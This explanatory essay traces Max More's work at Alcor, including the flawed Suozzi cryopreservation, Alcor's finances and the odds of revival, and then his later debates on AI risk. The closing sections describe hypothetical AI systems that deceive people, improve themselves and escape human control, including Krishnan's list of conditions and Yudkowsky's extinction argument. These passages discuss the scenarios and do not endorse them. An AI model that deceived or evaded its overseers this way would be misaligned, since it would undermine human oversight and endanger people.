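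The hospice discharged Suozzi on 15 January, and her family moved her to a flat near Alcor. Two days later she stopped breathing. The hospice promised a nurse within 20 minutes, but the nurse took more than an hour. Alcor's medical response director, Aaron Drake, arrived quickly, and More followed minutes later. Until the nurse came, the two men could do little except prepare their equipment, while the family packed ice around Suozzi's head and chest.

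| Time, 17 January 2013 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5.55 | Suozzi stops breathing |
| 7.00 | The nurse pronounces her dead |
| 7.03 | Chest compressions begin in the ice bath |
| 7.20 | The compression machine's battery fails, and a team member takes over by hand for five minutes |
| 7.45 | The team reaches Alcor |
| 9.43 | Surgeons remove the head |
| About 10.00 | The pump starts to wash out the blood |
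| 10.19 | Cryoprotectant begins to flow, and continues until 13.15 |
| 13.40 | The final cooling begins |

The battery was one of several avoidable failures. The temperature recorder's batteries were also dead, and the team had left behind the device that circulates water in the ice bath to speed up cooling. It was still missing when they reached Alcor, where someone had to ask for it several times. (More later listed reintroducing this device among his achievements.) Staff disagreed about how cold the patient should be before surgery. At 9.51 the head fell out of its holding ring, and someone put it back a minute later. Chana de Wolf, who wrote the case report, recommended checklists and regular battery tests. But she judged that the early discharge from the hospice, which led to the nurse arriving late, did by far the most harm.

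Alcor has given three accounts of the result. Its first summary reported that everything after the pronouncement of death "went smoothly". In 2014 De Wolf concluded that the cryoprotectant had achieved almost nothing, because scans seemed to show little of it in the brain and the brain had hardly shrunk, whereas well-protected brains normally do. In October 2015 Alcor calibrated the scans and found that she had been too pessimistic. Its *Corrigendum (correction) for Case A-2643* reported that about half of the brain, excluding the tumour and the fluid-filled cavities, had reached or come close to the concentration needed to vitrify. The rest froze with varying amounts of protection. Alcor now presumes that the hour without circulation made the brain's blood vessels leaky, and that this kept the brain from shrinking.

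The correction is convincing about where the cryoprotectant went. The temperature records also support it, because they lack the pause that freezing water would have caused near the two probes. But a scan of this kind can't show whether the connections between neurons survived that hour or the freezing, so nobody can yet say whether Suozzi is dead by More's information-based test of death.

Hal Finney, who had written for *Extropy* about electronic cash, became a patient in August 2014 under much better conditions. He had the motor neurone disease ALS and had asked Alcor to preserve him once he could no longer communicate. An air ambulance took him to Scottsdale, where a hospital near Alcor disconnected his ventilator while Alcor's team waited. He lived for another 38 hours, but the team could start as soon as he died. He paid with life insurance and bitcoins donated by admirers, according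 to Alcor's *Case Summary* of his cryopreservation. It describes him as a whole-body patient, though Alcor lists him elsewhere as a neuro patient.

### Critics and relatives

More replied to Alcor's critics in his second update, in the second-quarter 2011 issue of Cryonics magazine. Some of them attacked Alcor's fees but also complained of imperfect equipment and too few medical professionals, and they wanted more government regulation. More accused them of perfectionism. He pointed out that the best cryoprotectants cost more than glycerol, and that money spent on a chartered jet can't go to research or patient care. He compared these critics to defenders of the precautionary principle, who in his view ignore the downsides of safety measures. He wrote that Alcor already followed workplace and shipping regulations and that further rules could destroy cryonics organisations. Instead, he promised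 continual improvement, which he called "cryo-kaizen" after the Japanese word for it.

More is right that a small non-profit has to make trade-offs, but that doesn't excuse what went wrong in Suozzi's case, because testing batteries and writing a checklist cost almost nothing. In the same update, More promised better written procedures for every crucial process, but three years later de Wolf was still asking for basic ones.

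More's angriest complaints were about members' families. Soon after he started, Alcor learned that a long-standing member had been dead for eight months. The man's two daughters had both signed a statement supporting his cryopreservation, but neither had told Alcor of his death. More concluded from the man's financial arrangements that they had kept quiet for the money, and he advised members not to rely on relatives who would gain if Alcor never heard of the death. He gave only his own side of the story.

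Delays remained a problem. In January 2016 a friend told Alcor that a member in Massachusetts had died the day before. According to Alcor's *Case Summary*, the family gave no details, so Alcor sent Drake to claim the body, using the member's legal documents, before an autopsy or cremation could take place. A delay this long can do far more damage than the hour Suozzi lost.

### Money and members

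In a farewell letter that Alcor published in 2020, More wrote that he had raised almost $6 million in donations, moved the budget "from in the red to in the black", and taken part in or overseen dozens of cryopreservations. Some of this can be checked against the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Alcor Life Extension Foundation Inc*. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the surplus or deficit reflects all of Alcor's revenue, including fees and investment income.

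| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 8.05 | 2.00 | +7.21 |
| 2011 | 4.83 | 3.17 | +2.27 |
| 2012 | 1.02 | 1.73 | +0.11 |
| 2013 | 0.77 | 5.74 | −3.76 |
| 2014 | 1.02 | 1.71 | +0.33 |
| 2015 | 1.04 | 1.85 | +0.13 |
| 2016 | 0.67 | 1.77 | −0.23 |
| 2017 | 1.05 | 1.68 | +2.10 |
| 2018 | 6.21 | 15.64 | −8.47 |
| 2019 | 2.02 | 4.94 | −1.59 |
| 2020 | 14.34 | 4.39 | +11.17 |

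The fundraising claim looks plausible. Contributions from 2011 to 2019 came to about $18.6 million, so More claimed credit for roughly a third of them.

The claim about the budget is harder to accept as stated. Alcor had a large surplus in the year before More arrived, and it ran deficits in four of his nine full years, including the last two. Most of the 2017 surplus came from selling assets. Alcor also had a very large surplus in 2020, but More and his successor each led it for part of that year.

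But these totals may be a poor guide to how well he managed day-to-day spending, because one large gift can make a bad year look good. Pay made up less than 5% of the $15.6 million Alcor spent in 2018, so high pay did not cause that year's deficit. ProPublica also lists a separate Alcor care trust, which has filed its own returns since 2017 and held $23 million in 2023. A transfer to that trust could explain the 2018 deficit, but that is a guess. More probably meant that he had balanced the operating budget, and he may well have done so, but the filings don't establish it.

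Alcor's membership grew steadily but slowly, from 932 at the end of 2010 to 1,310 in May 2020, the month More stepped down, according to Cryonics magazine (2020). This was an increase of about 40%, or some 40 people a year, compared with 19 in the year before he took over. He had tried several ways to speed up growth, including talks, online videos and a scheme that waived dues for members who recruited others. By May 2020 Alcor had 177 patients, over 70 more than when he started, which is consistent with his claim of "dozens".

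More admitted to limited success in modernising Alcor's computer systems, which he had wanted to do since his first weeks. By the end, Alcor had online accounting and a cloud backup of patient and member files. Elsewhere in the letter he wrote that he had "pushed" for written procedures and for trained substitutes in some core jobs, both needs he had identified in 2011, but he did not say how far he got.

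### Research and the frozen worms

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist and self-described sceptical member of Alcor, published a challenge in the same 2011 issue in which More answered his critics. Hayworth thought that revival required the brain's precise wiring to survive, and he reported that most of his colleagues assumed cryonics destroyed it. The published evidence he found consisted of a few papers with selected microscope images of distorted but recognisable tissue. He announced a prize for anyone who could preserve a whole brain well enough for other scientists to verify its connections.

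More agreed that Alcor depended too much on outside laboratories. By early 2012 he had moved research near the top of his priorities, though he conceded that there was little money for it. In his farewell letter he wrote that he had facilitated several projects, including the scanning that produced the images of Suozzi's brain and "the c. elegans work", an experiment on memory in a tiny worm.

In that experiment, published in 2015, the researchers vitrified worms that had learned a behaviour, revived them and found that they still behaved in the same way. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a later article that one of the experimenters co-wrote, treats this as proof of principle that a learned response can survive vitrification in a living animal. It also notes that nobody has independently replicated the result.

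This is evidence that extreme cold does not always erase what an animal has learned, but it is only weak evidence about Alcor's patients. *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The worm is also only about a millimetre long, so cryoprotectant does not have far to travel. In Suozzi's case, it flowed through the brain's blood vessels for almost three hours and still spread unevenly. The worms were alive when the experiment began, whereas Alcor has to wait until its patients are legally dead, often after a long illness, and cannot revive them to test their memory. The experiment also tested only learning, while More's dissertation gave far more weight to a person's values and projects.

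Most neuroscientists who spoke to the New York Times about Suozzi doubted that anyone could turn a preserved brain back into a mind in the foreseeable future. Harmon (2015), in *A Dying Young Woman's Hope in Cryonics and a Future*, quotes Cori Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who did not know whether a brain could ever be emulated on a computer but was sure that it was more than 50 years away. Winfried Denk of the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology could imagine it within 40 years. Both were discussing emulation, one of two routes that Suozzi had considered. The other was to repair the brain itself, which most supporters of cryonics hope for.

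### Public work and the handover

More made the case for cryonics to audiences outside Alcor, and he estimated that he had spoken to the media and the public hundreds of times. In December 2011 he told a TEDx audience in Hong Kong that it was absurd to abandon critically ill people when cryopreservation was an option. Two years later he showed a visiting blogger round Alcor's building and described cryonics as "critical care medicine taken to the next step" (Singularity Weblog, *My Video Tour of Alcor and Interview with CEO Max More*, 2013). He had made the same argument at greater length in his 1994 chapter on death.

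He also kept up his work on transhumanism, editing *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) with Vita-More. The book includes a chapter in which Hughes criticizes transhumanist ideas about the self, including More's.

Patrick Harris, who was already Alcor's chief operating officer in 2019, took over as chief executive in mid-May 2020. More had held the post for nearly nine and a half years, over three times the average tenure. He wrote in his letter that Alcor was growing more complex and needed "someone with more managerial and executive experience", and that Harris had gained that experience in large companies. More stayed on full-time as ambassador and president emeritus, and wrote that he looked forward to serving Alcor for another ten years.

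## Biostasis work and writing after Alcor, 2020–2026

More had hoped to serve Alcor for another ten years, but he stayed less than three. His time as ambassador and president emeritus ended in January 2023, according to his website, which gives no reason. In March 2023 he joined Biostasis Technologies, a non-profit research organisation that Aschwin de Wolf had founded the year before. According to Cryonics Wiki's *Biostasis Technologies*, the non-profit aims to help cryonics organisations improve their technology and results, and More is its director of communications. When he worked at Alcor, he thought it relied too heavily on outside researchers, some of whom he now speaks for.

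He has also written a book, *Biostasis: How Future Technologies Could Save Your Life*, which a speaker's biography, Munk Debates' *Max More*, describes as forthcoming. Giulio Prisco, an old friend from the extropians' list, reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More had finished it and was waiting for a publisher. Prisco's notes are undated but were online by 2 May 2026. The conversation probably took place after September 2025, because More mentioned a continuing series called "True Transhumanism" and no essay of that name had appeared in his newsletter by then. More told Prisco that biostasis should be people's "Plan A", a kind of emergency fund, because treatments for ageing might not arrive in time for their generation.

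Mike Perry, who had worked at Alcor for 37 years and written much of its history, died in April 2026 after a vehicle struck him. More went through the back issues of *Cryonics* up to 2009 and put more than fifty of Perry's historical essays online, according to Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026). The organisers of a September 2026 Brain Preservation Summit in Salem, Oregon, listed More as a speaker.

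### The odds of revival

In *What is the probability of cryonics working?* (2023), More also asked how to decide whether cryonics is worth it. He returned to the subject in May 2024 with "Failures of Nerve and Imagination", about how to judge the likelihood of reviving patients and of other futuristic propositions. The title echoes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought forecasters go wrong in two ways. In a failure of nerve, they have the relevant facts but won't accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, they don't allow for decisive facts that are still undiscovered.

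Someone who rules out revival because nobody can repair a vitrified brain today could be making either mistake. More made a similar argument in 1994, when he denied that the limits of current equipment could determine whether a patient was dead. But Clarke's warning applies only to excessive pessimism. It doesn't provide a probability of revival, and people could have cited it just as easily for technologies that never arrived.

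Ralph Merkle, who had written about uploading for *Extropy*, reports in *Will Cryonics Work?* that Clarke put the chance of cryonics working at 90% or more. Merkle's own estimate is 85% or higher, but it assumes most of what a sceptic would doubt: a good cryopreservation, a future that is not dystopian, and the development of both molecular nanotechnology and the means of revival roughly as Merkle expects.

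Other people have estimated the probability of each step and multiplied them. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (jefftk, 2012) reports results ranging from 1:4 to 1:435. The range is wide because small disagreements compound. If revival needs ten independent steps, someone who gives each step an 80% chance gets a total of about 11%, and someone who gives each step 60% gets about 0.6%.

In October 2025 researchers used Sermo, an online platform for verified health professionals, to survey 334 American doctors about preservation and revival. They published the results in May 2026. The doctors gave a median probability of 25.5% that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough of the information in the brain for future revival. When asked about revival itself, 27.9% rated it somewhat or very plausible and 47.0% rated it somewhat or very implausible.

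Advocates have overstated these figures. The doctors estimated the chance that the information would survive, which is only one of the steps to revival, but one item from the Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, presents their median as a 25% chance of eventual revival. Revival would also require the storage organisation to last, someone to invent a way to revive patients, and people to choose to use it. If each of these had a 50% chance, the overall chance would be about 3%, even for a patient preserved under ideal conditions. Elsewhere the Cryonics Society cites the survey as a sign of growing medical consensus, but a single survey can't show growth, and far more doctors rejected the idea than accepted it.

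A survey of opinion can't show whether the information survives. Few doctors study how the brain stores memory, and fewer still have examined preserved brains. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, but the correlation was weak (0.26), perhaps only because people who like the idea read more about it. The survey's lead author, McKenzie, also has ties to the field, and led *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), a forecasting paper that lists More last among its 14 authors.

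Scanning a preserved brain would be a huge task in itself. In *Afterlife*, Costandi (2026) describes how a Harvard-led team cut a cubic millimetre of human brain into more than 5,000 slices and imaged them, producing 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so scanning one at the same resolution would produce well over a billion terabytes.

The survey is better evidence of what doctors might be willing to do. About 71% supported prescribing anticoagulants to dying patients to improve their preservation, and 12% opposed it. For patients who combine preservation with medical assistance in dying, 44% supported starting the procedure before the heart stops and 29% opposed it. Kim Suozzi's team could not give her a drug to dissolve clots until more than an hour after she stopped breathing. Doctors who acted on these answers could spare later patients much of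 the damage caused by such delays, though it is easier to support these measures in a survey than to carry them out.

### Multiplying and adding the risks of AI

More's writing about AI had the same problem with multiplied probabilities. His essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" was out by June 2023, three months after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It repeated a list by the writer Rohit Krishnan of eight things that must all be true before AI could destroy humanity. The AI would need real intelligence, agency, the ability to act in the world and an alien morality, and it would have to be uncontrollable, unique, self-improving and deceptive. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all eight being true would be about 0.4%.

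The British futurist David Wood replied in *The rise of AI* (2023) that there are many routes to catastrophe, so their probabilities should be added. He pointed to hacking, design flaws, conditions the designers never foresaw, and unexpected interactions between AI systems. If four independent routes each had a 5% chance, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of them happened.

More replied under the post three days later. He admitted that he had been "uneasy" about multiplying and had ended up presenting his own list as a set of obstacles to disaster. He agreed that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks, but still thought a list of obstacles was mostly right for the scenario in which AI kills everyone. He should probably concede more, because the conditions are not independent even in that scenario. An AI that can improve itself and deceive people is also harder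 to control. If each condition had an 80% chance once the earlier ones held, the chance of all of them holding would be about 17%.

They also disagreed about regulation. Wood accused More of offering a choice between stopping AI and rushing ahead. More denied this and pointed out that his essay had proposed measures that would slow AI down, including product recalls, insurance and legal liability for the people who make and use it. He objected to a central department of AI because he thought it would follow its own incentives or fall under the influence of the industry it regulated. He gave American nuclear regulation as an example of the harm this does.

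More's point about agencies is serious, and Wood's remark that regulation "needn't be like that" doesn't answer it. But liability makes people pay for harm after it happens. This can deter a company from selling a faulty product. It is a much weaker deterrent against a disaster that would leave no courts and nobody to compensate, which is why Wood wanted different rules for local harm and for ruin.

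### Brakes on the Singularity

More started his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, while working for Biostasis Technologies. Its essays from March 2024 to September 2025 include two pieces arguing that economic growth need not run out of resources, a defence of transhumanism against the journalist Matt Taibbi, and a remembrance of Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity. In June 2025 More began a series on the Singularity with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", and "The Non-Singular Singularity" followed in August.

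More thinks economic, organisational, legal and psychological obstacles will slow technological progress. A new technology brings large gains only after people have reorganised their work around it. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor. More makes a similar point about customer-tracking software, which is of little use while salespeople refuse to share their leads. Countries also regulate differently, and many people distrust new technology. Even a superintelligent AI would have to work in an economy full of humans, so More expects a surge of progress rather than a sudden break. He already preferred the word "surge" in an interview quoted in 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), where he complained that the curves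 people draw for the Singularity become vertical, which would mean infinite change in a finite time.

He also doubts that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, because processing information faster doesn't necessarily solve harder problems. He thinks further progress would need a better understanding of intelligence. Extropians have long disagreed about this, and *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, an early defence of self-improving "seed AI", quotes More's doubts to rebut them.

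In the August essay, More asks whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A reader questioned whether change was accelerating at all. American productivity rose by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, or about 2.1% and 1.7% a year. A commenter, apparently More, agreed that AI had not yet sped up growth but replied that many believers in the Singularity expect a break in the trend, which past growth figures can't rule out.

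### The debate with Yudkowsky

On 9 January 2026 More debated AI online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Natasha Vita-More and the researcher Anders Sandberg, all veterans of the extropians' list. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with today's methods will kill everyone, because nobody understands the inner workings of such a system well enough to control its goals. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports More's reply that ageing is killing everyone alive and that AI could help prevent this, so not using it is also risky.

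A fuller but unofficial summary, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), adds that More asked why many AIs with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that a system with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would be as dangerous as a system with one. His answer addresses the number of goals, but is weaker against the possibility that rival AIs would hold each other back. More also feared that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI. Yudkowsky's own example gives some support to that fear. He imagined the United States and China agreeing to ban such AI and then bombing North Korea's data centres if it defected.

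The argument from ageing, as Wood describes it on his blog dw2, is that each day's delay in building superintelligent AI results in around 100,000 deaths. He replies that researchers could tackle ageing with biotechnology and the AI they already have. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who worked on the survey of doctors, has suggested that there would be less reason to hurry if dying people could be preserved with a fair chance of revival.

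More would find it hard to reject that suggestion, since he calls biostasis Plan A. He also told Prisco he doubted that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon. If he is right, these models are less dangerous than Yudkowsky thinks, but pausing their development would also cause fewer deaths than the argument from ageing implies.

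### AI by late 2026

According to Stellar Moments, More said in the debate that language models were reaching the limits of their growth, were running out of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. By the end of the year, the last claim had proved false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to certain problems, along with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a mathematician who had spent years on the conjecture, found a completely new construction in the proof. Ten days after the release, an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about which problems are hard for computers. It did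 so with no human input, according to Anthropic's account, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November and was also made with AI.

More's doubt that AI would soon solve much harder problems now looks weak, at least for mathematics, though this doesn't prove that language models will become superintelligent in every field. He could still be right about medicine, because a treatment for ageing has to go through years of experiments and trials, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.

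His separate claim about adoption has held up better. He told Prisco that new technology usually spreads along a slow S-curve because of regulation and culture. Waymo's driverless cars, which both men counted among the wonders of the day, are a good example. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet *Fortune* (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure. Adoption is not always slow, however, since more than a billion people already use AI.

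The best argument against More is that an intelligence explosion might not require most of society to adopt AI first. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. If it learns to do the rest, it could improve very quickly while most hospitals and law firms are still learning to use earlier versions. The companies would still need chips and electricity, which depend on factories, power stations and permits, so some of the constraints More describes would slow them too, but salespeople who won't share their leads would not.

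Slow institutions can also make rapid progress more dangerous. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people may have to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings much faster than institutions were designed to work. Competition makes it harder to slow progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a coordinated global slowdown would probably be good but sees rival companies and countries racing instead (*Import AI 458*, 2026). He also writes that he is struggling with how to live through the Singularity, which he treats as already under way.
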